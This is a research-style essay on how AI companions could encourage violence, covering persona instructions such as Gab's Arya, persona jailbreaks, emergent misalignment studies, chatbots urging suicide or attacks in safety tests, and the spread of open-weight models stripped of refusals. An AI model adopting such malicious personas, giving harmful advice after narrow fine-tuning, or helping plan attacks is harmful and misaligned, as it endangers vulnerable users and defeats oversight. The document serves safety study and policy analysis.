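A chatbot's maker can write a side into its instructions rather than wait for the user to pick one. Gab, a far-right social network, did this in early 2024, when it launched a platform with 91 chatbot characters, including Adolf Hitler and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. WIRED reporters got the default character, Arya, to list its instructions. These told it to believe that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. They also told it to discuss the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that white populations are being deliberately replaced, as a valid phenomenon.

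Arya's answers matched the instructions it described, although a chatbot's account of its own instructions can be incomplete or invented. It told the reporters that Donald Trump had won in 2020 and that climate change was a scam. The Hitler character called the Holocaust a propaganda campaign. Gab also offered left-wing characters, including Far-Left Helen, which described Gab and its founder as part of a far-right extremist movement. The platform could therefore produce opposite politics just by changing the character, although WIRED couldn't establish which model it ran on.

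The instructions WIRED reported gave Arya beliefs, some of which could motivate violence, but none told a character to urge it. A user would still have to go from holding such a belief to intending to attack someone. The reporters asked about history, elections and climate, so their article doesn't show how the characters would have responded to a user considering an attack.

In July 2025, Arya began answering users who tagged it on X, and it posted more than 56,000 replies within weeks, according to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* (2025). The group, which campaigns against antisemitism, quotes Gab's chief executive calling the chatbot's uncensored character "a foundational feature". The group says in one place that Gab trained the model on posts from its own site, and in another that there is no public information about the training, so it is hard to know how much of Arya's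 behaviour comes from its instructions rather than its training.

The same problem arises with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and it then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concluded that Grok's instructions and training material had probably both contributed.

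Controlled tests show that instructions alone can make a model far more likely to give harmful answers. *The Assistant Axis* tested three open-weight models that still had their safety training. With no persona, the models answered harmful questions harmfully between 0.5 and 4.5 percent of the time. When the instructions assigned a persona likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65 and 89 percent. One persona was an environmental extremist who promotes violence, and the model playing it approved of destroying equipment or a facility if that would protect the environment.

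So a persona can both get past refusals and supply an attitude, and for some purposes a maker may not need a model with its refusals removed. The choice of persona also matters, because the researchers found that a model moved about equally far from its usual assistant character when playing an angel or a demon, but gave more harmful answers as the demon.

### Training a character into the model

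The best-known early example of training a model towards extremism is GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an open-weight model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism. He then used the model to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the same board, and some readers took the bots for people. Many AI researchers condemned the experiment, and the site hosting the model soon blocked access to it. The model had learned to imitate the forum, but Kilcher had not trained it to befriend anyone or to push a particular person towards an attack.

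In 2023, according to WIRED, 4chan users adapted a language model from Facebook into chatbots that experts thought could enable radicalisation by promoting violence. This case is closer to the threat, but the experts were judging what the chatbots could do rather than measuring what they did.

Researchers have since studied more carefully how training can give a model a lasting character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open-weight models to take on each of 11 characters. One character was gentle and loving, another flattered the user and always agreed, and a third was a saboteur that hid its malice in helpful-looking advice.

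The team then tried to break the characters by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models that had only been instructed to play a character often went back to answering as the usual helpful assistant. Models trained to have a character stayed in character more reliably. They also did so when the ordinary model had written the first answer in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. A program that guessed the character from this second answer scored between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

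Trained characters were also usually more coherent. An AI judge preferred their answers to those of instructed characters in 89 and 93 percent of comparisons for two models, but in only 57 percent for the third. A maker who wants a companion to behave consistently therefore has a reason to train it rather than just instruct it.

In the same experiment, the team asked loving, sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of one model where to buy steroids. All of them declined to help, each in its own style. Training can evidently change how a chatbot relates to its user without removing its refusals. People can also remove the refusals and keep the friendly manner.

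Of the 11 characters, the saboteur is the most like a dangerous companion, but the resemblance is limited. Its training made it more argumentative and less remorseful, and it gave subtly bad advice to the user. The training also cut one model's score on a general knowledge test from 67 to 54 percent, perhaps because the character is meant to give wrong answers. A recruiter would want a chatbot that is warm towards the user and hostile towards somebody else. Maiya and colleagues trained warmth and malice as separate characters, so their results don't show how well the two would combine.

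### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change a model's character in ways its developer never intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

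The altered model answered most questions normally, and its rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on which questions it was asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the team had selected, but only 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48 it had fixed in advance.

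Betley's team also ran a control in which the training examples presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, which suggests that it depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

Wang and colleagues then found the same effect outside programming. They trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong advice in any one of these fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. The model trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

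They repeated this with the version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they instead rewarded a smaller reasoning model for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it. A model without safety training might therefore be easier to turn malicious, depending on the training method.

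Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, fine-tuning eight open-weight models on 13 sets of examples known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, abuse, sycophancy and hostility to humanity, using questions on subjects the training didn't cover. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. For instance, a model that misbehaved in 20 percent of its answers before training and 60 percent after it would score 0.5, because the rate rose 40 points out of a possible 80.

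Average scores ranged from 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model to 0.001 for a recent Qwen model. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero, so the bad answers raised the scores, not fine-tuning itself. Larger models were not consistently safer. The two newest models changed least, but the team suspects that its training method didn't reach much of the new Qwen model's unusual internal structure. The other, from Google, still became considerably more deceptive.

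Refusals changed very little in these experiments. Two of Google's older models refused slightly more often after the harmful training, yet each scored about 0.22. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) similarly found that their altered model gave harmful answers to harmless questions but handled openly harmful questions much as before. A safety test that counts only refusals could easily miss such a chatbot.

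### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training a model to give bad advice strengthens the villain, which then influences the model's answers on every other subject.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, called features, and looked for those that became more active after harmful training. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. Several other influential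 features were related to sarcasm.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues obtained similar results in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. If they are right, the features behind a malicious character are in the model before anybody tampers with it.

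Another explanation is that the model learns from the intention that its training examples imply. The security-course control supports this, but Nadaf could not fully reproduce its result in a 14-billion-parameter model. After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8 percent after training on the supposedly harmless educational version. The expected difference did appear in the model's internal response to the first step of training, so intention may have an effect too weak to show in the answers of a model this size.

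Other results suggest that the details of training matter more than either explanation implies:

- In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model became broadly misaligned when the researcher trained a small add-on to its weights, but not when the same examples updated all of the weights.
- *Position* (2026), a critique of this field, reports misaligned answers 4.5 to 5.9 percent of the time after training on odd but harmless tastes. Training on malicious code has produced similar rates.
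- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, as well as pushing it towards a bad one.

This disagreement affects how plausible the threat is. If harmful training strengthens a general villain persona, a maker who trains a companion to encourage violence may also get one that lies to users, insults them and gives them bad advice. Users might abandon such a chatbot before it influenced them. If the spread of bad behaviour depends instead on the implied intention or on the training method, a maker might be able to keep the companion kind in every other respect. None of these studies tested that directly, but Domingues and colleagues found differences between models with the same overall rate of misalignment, which suggests that bad traits needn't all come together.

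### Detecting and correcting a change of character

Research on features has also produced ways to detect a change of character early. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, activity in the toxic persona feature distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one. It rose even when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. A company that fine-tunes companion chatbots could use a check like this to catch a problem that test questions would miss.

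*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a related tool called a persona vector. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it shows a trait and while it doesn't, then take the difference between the two averages. They can use this vector to monitor the trait during a conversation, or subtract it from the model's activity to suppress the trait without retraining. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, so the tool could also help somebody who wants that effect.

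*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before harmful training helped to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

Developers should probably not count on a small set of good examples to fix a misaligned model permanently. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with 120 examples of good code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Rao and colleagues saw an equally quick recovery in a 14-billion-parameter model, but then noticed that their good examples were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the corrected model misaligned again.

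Prevention during training may work better. Nadaf identified a pattern of internal activity that bad characters shared across four subjects, and blocked it while the model was learning from harmful examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas three attempts to edit the misalignment out of a finished model failed. However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

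*The Assistant Axis* describes a safeguard for a model that is already in use. It measures how far the model's internal activity has moved from its normal assistant character and keeps it within a set limit. This cut harmful answers to persona-based prompts by nearly 60 percent without reducing the model's abilities. But all these methods need the cooperation of whoever trains or runs the model. They could help a careless company, but a recruiter with a private copy would have no reason to use them.

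### Over weeks of conversation

Most of this research uses very short conversations. Maiya and colleagues tested whether their characters held for one or two answers, and the main tests of emergent misalignment use single questions. A companion that leads someone towards violence would probably have to remember that person's grievances, keep the same personality and stay believable for weeks.

*The Assistant Axis* includes the longest controlled conversations in this group of studies, at 15 exchanges. The models stayed close to their normal character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when a simulated user talked about emotional problems or asked about the model's inner life. In one case, a model talking to a distressed user ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. This kind of drift could make an ordinary companion dangerous. It also suggests that a maker can't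 assume a malicious character will stay as designed, because how close a model stayed to its normal character depended mainly on the user's latest message.

Real conversations last much longer. Some of the people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over several months, and all of them formed a bond with the chatbot. So a mainstream model can keep someone attached for that long, but it did not always keep its personality without help. One user repeatedly pasted a message into new conversations to bring back the character he knew, and others invented rituals to check that they were still talking to the same one. Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, so they show little about whether a small model trained to be malicious could do the same.

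Harmful training may make a chatbot worse at sustaining a long relationship. All eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested gave a smaller share of coherent answers after such training, and in the worst case the share fell by more than 26 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona in GPT-4o, it answered like a comically evil character. A lonely person is unlikely to confide in such a character for long. The trained characters in *Open Character Training* were more natural, which suggests that a patient developer could make a harmful companion more convincing.

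None of these experiments trained a model specifically to encourage violence and then measured how well it had learned to do so. The eight behaviours in Domingues and colleagues' study do not include it. Wang and colleagues' score would count an answer that urged an attack, but would not distinguish it from bad medical advice or tips for fraud. Other AI models did most of the grading, and they assessed whether answers were harmful, coherent or in character, but not whether the answers would persuade anyone.

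## What the companion format adds

A companion agent keeps the same persona, usually remembers earlier conversations, expresses affection and answers at any hour. Its maker also has a business interest in keeping people using it. All of these could make encouragement of violence more effective. There is fairly good evidence that some companions challenge their users less than ordinary assistants do, but which feature is responsible is much less clear. Controlled trials have mostly measured loneliness and dependence, which are very different from willingness to hurt somebody.

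### How each feature could strengthen encouragement

A stable persona gives the user somebody to trust. People tend to attribute understanding and intentions to a machine that answers them fluently, even when they know how it works. Dukić and colleagues treat this tendency, called the ELIZA effect, as one of the foundations of the risk from companions. A name and a consistent personality probably strengthen it. Approval of a violent plan then seems to come from a friend, whose opinion matters more to most people than a search engine's output.

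Memory lets a companion return to a grievance. If a manager humiliated the user in March, the companion can bring it up in June, when he might otherwise have stopped thinking about it. But memory could also protect people, because a chatbot with memory can detect a pattern that no single message reveals. In Dukić and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's assistant Claude did this within single conversations: it detected that a series of messages was heading towards extremism and suggested that the user talk to people he trusted. The tests stopped at ten exchanges, so they don't show whether months of memory would harm or protect users.

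Affection makes approval more rewarding, and it can also set the chatbot against other people in the user's life. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls a character that acted offended when reporters said they wanted help from humans, and discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline. This is a single example and concerns suicide rather than an attack on others, but a companion that acted jealous could also keep somebody planning an attack away from a friend or relative who might talk him out of it.

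Sympathy alone doesn't seem to be the problem, though. Dukić and colleagues recorded how often each chatbot validated the user's emotions and found no clear pattern. Character.AI did so in 44.4 percent of responses and ChatGPT in 43.3 percent, while the companion app Nomi, which had one of the two highest risk scores among mainstream systems, did so in only 15.6 percent. Emotional validation accompanied 38.8 percent of the responses that offered counterarguments and 4.3 percent of those that encouraged or escalated, so a chatbot can evidently sympathize with a user while disagreeing with him.

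Constant availability matters because anger often fades. Someone furious at three in the morning usually has to wait to talk to a friend, and by then he may feel differently. A companion answers while he is still angry. Its answer could encourage violence or calm him down, so constant availability probably amplifies whatever the companion already tends to do.

The business interest is easier to document than its effects. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney told the US Senate that companion platforms profit from young people's emotional dependency. Torney spoke for Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, so this is an advocate's view. General assistants also encourage long use. According to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), the Centre found that 99 percent of ChatGPT's responses in one test included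 a prompt to continue the conversation.

Long use can also become expensive for the company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) mentions lawsuits by families over suicide and self-harm. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company reports that the court approved the procedures for a sale on November 4. The platform is still running, but the company has said it will close it if no suitable buyer appears. Fear of lawsuits gives an established company a reason to make its companions safer, but an anonymous developer has much less to lose.

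### Loneliness and dependence

Companions seem to help lonely people, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues report that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, week-long study, the companion reduced loneliness consistently. Much of the benefit seemed to come from users feeling heard.

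A longer trial had more mixed results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to produce less emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

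In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both. The trial also used a general assistant, so it didn't measure the effects of a persona designed for romance.

Neither set of experiments measured aggression, and it isn't clear whether the results suggest a higher or lower risk of violence. If a companion makes an isolated man feel heard, its approval of violence might influence him more. But feeling heard might also make him less desperate, and so less likely to consider violence at all. Which effect is larger could depend on how the companion responds when he brings up a grievance, and in tests companions and assistants have responded differently.

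### Companions compared with assistants

Dukić and colleagues gave each response a risk score from 1, for one that clearly discouraged harm, to 5, for one that endorsed or facilitated it. The three mainstream companions averaged 2.0 and the six mainstream assistants 1.5. The difference was statistically significant, though both averages are low. The figures for individual systems, each based on about 180 responses, overlap considerably:

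| System | Type | Average risk | Accepted a harmful framing without challenge | Responses scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 48.9% | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 42.5% | 6 |
| Character.AI | Companion | 1.6 | 20.6% | 5 |
| Gemini | Assistant | 1.9 | 23.9% | 14 |
| Meta AI | Assistant | 1.8 | 19.4% | 3 |
| ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok | Assistants | 1.1 to 1.4 | 3.3% to 7.2% | 0 to 2 each |

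The companions produced 33 of the 54 riskiest responses, but 22 of those came from Nomi. Without Nomi, about 3 percent of the companions' responses scored 4 or 5, compared with about 2 percent of the assistants'. Character.AI's average was lower than that of Gemini or Meta AI. So the companion label is a poor guide to how an individual product will behave.

The clearest difference between the companions and the assistants was how much their risk scores rose during a conversation, which a single-question test could not have measured. Nomi's average score started at 1.4 and rose by 1.5 points over ten exchanges, and Replika's started at 1.6 and rose by 0.8. Among the assistants whose changes the team reports, the largest rise was 0.5, for DeepSeek, and Claude's score didn't change. In some conversations, Nomi rejected an extremist claim at first but had adopted it by the tenth reply.

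The style of the companions' replies may explain part of the difference. Their replies averaged 61 words, compared with 393 for the assistants, and often ended with a friendly question. Friends write to each other this way, but such short replies leave little room to explain why a conspiracy theory is false. Only 3 percent of the companions' responses combined a clear challenge with detailed guidance or sources of help, while this was the most common kind of response from five of the six assistants. Another 28.9 percent of the companions' responses made a clear challenge without the detail.

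The safeguards on companions can also be clumsy. When a user claimed that Jews who stayed silent about the war in Gaza were complicit in crimes, Replika thanked the user for a pair of jeans. The researchers suspect that a safety filter produced some irrelevant answers like this. Changing the subject avoids endorsing the claim but gives the user no reason to doubt it.

These results still don't isolate the effect of the format. The three companions run on different underlying models from the assistants, and the researchers gave them personality traits such as being judgement-free and edgy. An assistant told to behave that way might also have accepted more of the user's claims. A better experiment would use the same model for every test and add a persona, memory and affection separately to see what each changes.

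The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy purposes. It attributes the risks to the underlying technology and to design features such as sycophancy. The overlap in the table supports this, and so do the real conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which were mostly with a general assistant. But a company that sells companionship has more reason to include these features and make them stronger.

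Dukić and colleagues also found that none of the ten systems suggested or encouraged violence, and nearly all pushed back when it came up. Even Gab's Arya, which readily promoted extremist ideas, insisted on legal means. The companions' higher scores therefore mostly reflect agreement with hateful beliefs. However, mainstream systems sometimes left violence unchallenged or treated it as a likely outcome, most often when the user was considering action. Five of Nomi's responses fell into this category.

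### Ten chatbots and 18 planned attacks

Another test did find a companion encouraging violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025 and published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys with accounts in the United States and Ireland. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and assassinations. According to ASIS, the messages hinted at the supposed attacker's motive with details such as racist remarks or terms from incel forums. The researchers then asked about targets and weapons.

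The researchers collected 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot. According to the Center's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, eight of the ten chatbots were typically willing to help: Replika, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Character.AI. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Gizmodo reports that 76 percent of all responses to the American accounts were helpful and 20 percent were refusals.

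Claude's results show why it is useful to record discouragement separately from refusal. Claude refused to give practical help in 49 of its 72 responses, or 68 percent, but tried to discourage the user in 76 percent, so at least five or six responses must have discouraged the user without refusing. Someone who gets a little information along with a serious attempt to change his mind may be less dangerous than someone who gets only a refusal and asks elsewhere, although the test couldn't measure that.

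Character.AI encouraged violence in seven responses, about one in ten of its total. Replika, the other companion in the test, assisted the supposed attackers, but the Center singled out only Character.AI for encouraging them, so the companion format evidently doesn't produce encouragement on its own. An assistant could also sound approving. DeepSeek ended one exchange about choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

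The choice of persona may have made a large difference. According to Gizmodo, the researchers tested Character.AI using a character based on Gojo Satoru, a fighter with supernatural powers from the Japanese series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. When asked how to punish a health insurance executive, the character told the user to find the executive and use a "technique", then suggested an ordinary weapon for someone without a technique. Dukić and colleagues tested a loyal, honest friend persona on the same platform and found no encouragement of violence. Their prompts were different too, but a character whose stories are largely about fighting is more likely to give such advice than a friend persona is.

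IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* includes responses from several of the companies. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models, and Character.AI stressed its disclaimers that conversations are fictional. The point about newer models is reasonable, since the test is now a year old and companies have replaced most of the models in it, but only another test would show whether the replacements are better. Plans to test new models as they come out were mentioned at the Center's May 2026 meeting with Better Internet for Kids.

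The Center for Countering Digital Hate also campaigns with these findings. Its petition page, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, argues that the necessary safeguards already exist and that too many companies put speed and profit first. This is a reason to read the Center's headlines carefully, but the refusals by Claude and My AI show that a popular chatbot can decline most of these requests. A more serious limitation for judging companions is that the researchers had no relationship with the chatbot. They arrived with a violent purpose and asked practical questions, so the seven encouraging replies may understate or overstate what happens after months of friendly conversation.

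Other tests of Character.AI found harmful content but measured it less precisely. ParentsTogether Action (2025), a campaign group, counted 98 instances of violence or harm to the user or others in its conversations with the platform's characters. That total includes both encouragement of self-harm and violence towards other people, so it can't be compared with the Center's seven cases.

### Nomi and the case against filters

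In April 2025 Raffaele Ciriello, an academic who studies AI companions, published an account in The Conversation of his own conversations with Nomi, which is listed in the AI Incident Database. He made his requests increasingly extreme, and the companion went along with them and added suggestions of its own. He was using the commercial app as sold, and nobody had removed guardrails from its model. In a republished version, *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* (Ciriello, 2025), he accepts that such products can help with loneliness but calls for much stronger regulation.

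The company replied that people can manipulate any major language model into producing harmful content, and that the test results didn't reflect Nomi's normal behaviour. It called the test a bad-faith attempt, complained that it hadn't received the evidence it asked for, and said that many users had found the app a great support. The response is partly fair, because Ciriello was one person testing one app, was looking for failures, and didn't compare the app with an ordinary assistant.

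However, the later results from Dukić and colleagues weaken the company's defence. They simulated users with grievances and didn't try to get around any safeguards, yet Nomi moved further towards extremist views than any other system they tested. Their conversations were much milder than Ciriello's, and Nomi didn't encourage violence in them, so they support his concern about the direction of Nomi's replies more than they support his worst examples.

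In early 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that a Nomi companion had encouraged a user to kill himself. Nomi's maker, which according to the headline "doesn't want to 'censor' it", argued that blocking words and rejecting every conversation about sensitive subjects has serious consequences of its own. It preferred to teach its companions to listen and to care about the user.

This argument has some merit, since a person who admits to violent thoughts and immediately gets a refusal may stop admitting them. Dukić and colleagues also warn that disengaging doesn't reduce the risk of harm, and they want companies to build better ways to calm people down and refer them to help. But a company can let the user discuss any subject and still forbid the companion to endorse an attack. Such a rule would leave him free to describe his anger, and would fit the company's stated aim of caring about him.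 An objection that is harder to answer is that the rule would also affect stories.

### When role-play stops being fiction

Many people write stories with companions, and stories often need villains. A crime writer may want a character who urges an accomplice to kill someone, and a character that kept proposing peaceful solutions would be useless for that role. Character.AI defended its platform on similar grounds in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), describing user-created characters as entertainment and saying that every chat reminds users to treat what a character says as fiction. According to Futurism, even characters modelled on real killers often have "an air of fan fiction".

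A character's violent dialogue can encourage a user who no longer treats it as fiction. If a character says that a traitor deserves to die, a novelist can use the line in a story, but someone who has started to believe in the character, and who thinks of his former business partner as the traitor, hears a friend's approval. The text may be identical in both cases, and the company can't directly observe what the user believes.

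In the Nomi suicide case, described in Harrison Dupré's *Alarms Raised*, Al Nowatzki had talked for months with Erin, a companion he had created as a romantic partner. He then invented a story involving Erin, a second bot and a love triangle, and the conversation that followed ended with Erin telling him to kill himself. Nowatzki liked to explore what chatbots would do and did not intend to follow the instruction. A user in a worse state could have reached the same point by the same steps, and the app had no reliable way to tell the two apart.

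Disclaimers help less than they might seem to, because the character can contradict them during the conversation. Common Sense Media warns that Character.AI's companions may claim to be real despite the disclaimers, and that this could confuse users. Months of affectionate messages may also outweigh a notice the user read on the first day. A disclaimer may be enough for most people, who know they are playing, but have little effect on the few who no longer see the conversation as play.

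Gojo's reply about the insurance executive shows how a single message can mix fiction and reality. The technique exists only in the series, but the occupation and the weapon are real, and the user had asked about punishing someone in that occupation. Character.AI's filter reacted only after the character had written the message. A stricter filter could block every threat of this kind, but it would also block a good deal of ordinary fantasy writing.

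Some signs might separate the two cases better than violent language does. A story is more worrying when the user replaces an invented victim with a real neighbour, adds an actual address or asks whether the character would still approve outside the game. These signs are imperfect, since writers use real places and research their plots. They also tend to emerge over several conversations, so a company could detect them only by using the memory that makes the companion attractive and reading conversations that users consider private.

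Even people who read a whole conversation disagree about whether a user is dangerous or only venting. In an interview about the Christchurch Call Foundation's benchmark, Jankowicz asked the foundation's Mackenzie Rice how it distinguishes the two. Rice answered that the human judges often had different views of the risk, so a chatbot fails a conversation when a majority of them say it should. The judges would presumably disagree even more about fiction.

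Violent role-play may well be harmless for most users. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that violent video games don't make the average player more violent and suggests that the same may be true of chatbots. It sees a greater risk for people with severe mental health problems, but adds that evidence about suicide doesn't necessarily apply to homicide. Unlike a video game villain, a companion can also know the user's name and remember who hurt them. A company could make its characters break character whenever these details come up, but some users pay because the characters stay in role.

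## Who builds and distributes unrestricted agents

Most people who make chatbots without guardrails seem to want sexual role-play, help with hacking or simply fewer refusals. Researchers have found only a few extremist projects, and these are either small or unfinished. But an extremist can build on the models that hobbyists already publish with the guardrails removed.

### Four ways to reach a user

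The main channels differ in who could notice misuse and who could do anything about it.

| Channel | Who can see misuse | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Public model repository, where people share models | Staff and visitors can see what people publish and how often others download it, but not what happens to a model afterwards | Staff can remove a model or close an account, but cannot recall copies |
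| Private use on a personal computer | Only the user, unless somebody examines the computer | Nobody can do so remotely |
| Hosted service, where a company runs the model for its customers | The company, and any inference provider it buys from, if they keep records and check them | Either can block a customer or withdraw the model |
| Platform for user-made characters | The platform, which holds the conversations, and other users if the character is public | The platform can delete the character, filter its messages or close the account |

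A model can pass through several of these channels. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes the usual route from a model's maker to an ordinary user. One person removes the model's refusals and publishes the result. Someone else, usually a stranger, compresses it to run on a cheaper computer and publishes that copy. A developer then builds an app around it. The code of 110 such apps refers to Telegram, a messaging service where people can message a bot much as they would a friend. The user needs no technical skill and may not know which model they are talking to.

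The study counted at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 redistributors, and only about a quarter of the makers also redistributed models. Most makers published only one model. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the repository, but copies of its models are still circulating, according to 10a Labs.

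Hosted services already sell something close to a companion without guardrails. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined websites that advertised uncensored chat and identified the models behind 65 of them. Of these sites, 52 used at least one model that lacked guardrails. Of those 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

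General inference providers have offered fewer such models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace in October 2025. But 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a model stripped of its guardrails from a prolific hobbyist and now sells access to it. The company also sells access to an uncensored role-play model, at $0.50 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input.

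At that price, serving a large audience would be expensive for an extremist group. If each user sent 100 messages a day and the model reread 5,000 tokens of conversation each time, the reading alone would cost 25 cents per user per day, or more than $900,000 a year for 10,000 users. A group with its own computers might pay less, and someone who runs a copy at home just for himself pays for little more than electricity.

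### Counting the models

In September 2025, Sokhansanj, an engineer at Drexel University, searched the largest public model-hosting site for names, tags and descriptions that suggested a model had lost its safety training. The search found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding a single model, from 1,303 accounts. These made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on the site.

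The study also tested whether the models were as unrestricted as their labels claimed. Sokhansanj selected 20 modified models from the main families and sizes, added five unmodified ones for comparison, and gave each model 50 harmful requests. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. GPT-5 graded the answers. Sokhansanj checked 300 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on compliance in 99.7 percent of cases. Larger models were not consistently more or less compliant. Only about 3 percent of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the models still worked after their refusals were removed.

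The sample was small and not random, and most of the modified models had no unmodified version in the test. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39 percent of the requests, while the other four complied with 18 percent or fewer. The requests covered fraud, discrimination and disinformation, and some tested Chinese rules on political speech that have no equivalent in most democracies. The 80 percent average is therefore good evidence that people can easily obtain models that rarely refuse, but a poor guide to how those models respond to someone who talks about violence.

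Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads, with figures missing for 837 of the repositories. More than a thousand accounts publish models, but five received 60.6 percent of the downloads and 20 received 85.8 percent. (The paper's abstract gives the 60 percent figure for the top 5 percent of accounts, but the detailed results show that it is for five accounts.) Most of the busiest accounts appear to belong to individuals or small teams.

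Other researchers have reached different totals because they counted different things:

| Source | What the count includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories whose descriptions suggest weakened safety training, September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without guardrails, including some that never had safety training, up to March 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Repositories with original stripped models, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
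| 10a Labs | Repositories with compressed copies of stripped models, same period | 8,164 |
| NPR | Models stripped by direct editing of their weights, May 2026 | Over 6,000 |

The last figure was about 600 in 2024, according to NPR, which also cites NCITE's research. NCITE found that models stripped of guardrails by direct editing now outnumber those stripped in other ways, probably because direct editing has become so easy. After a tool automated it in November 2025, the number of original stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, by 10a Labs' count. ThreatDown, a security company, counted new models that their makers had openly labelled as free of guardrails, which rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026. ThreatDown has products to sell, but its figures show the same upward trend as the others.

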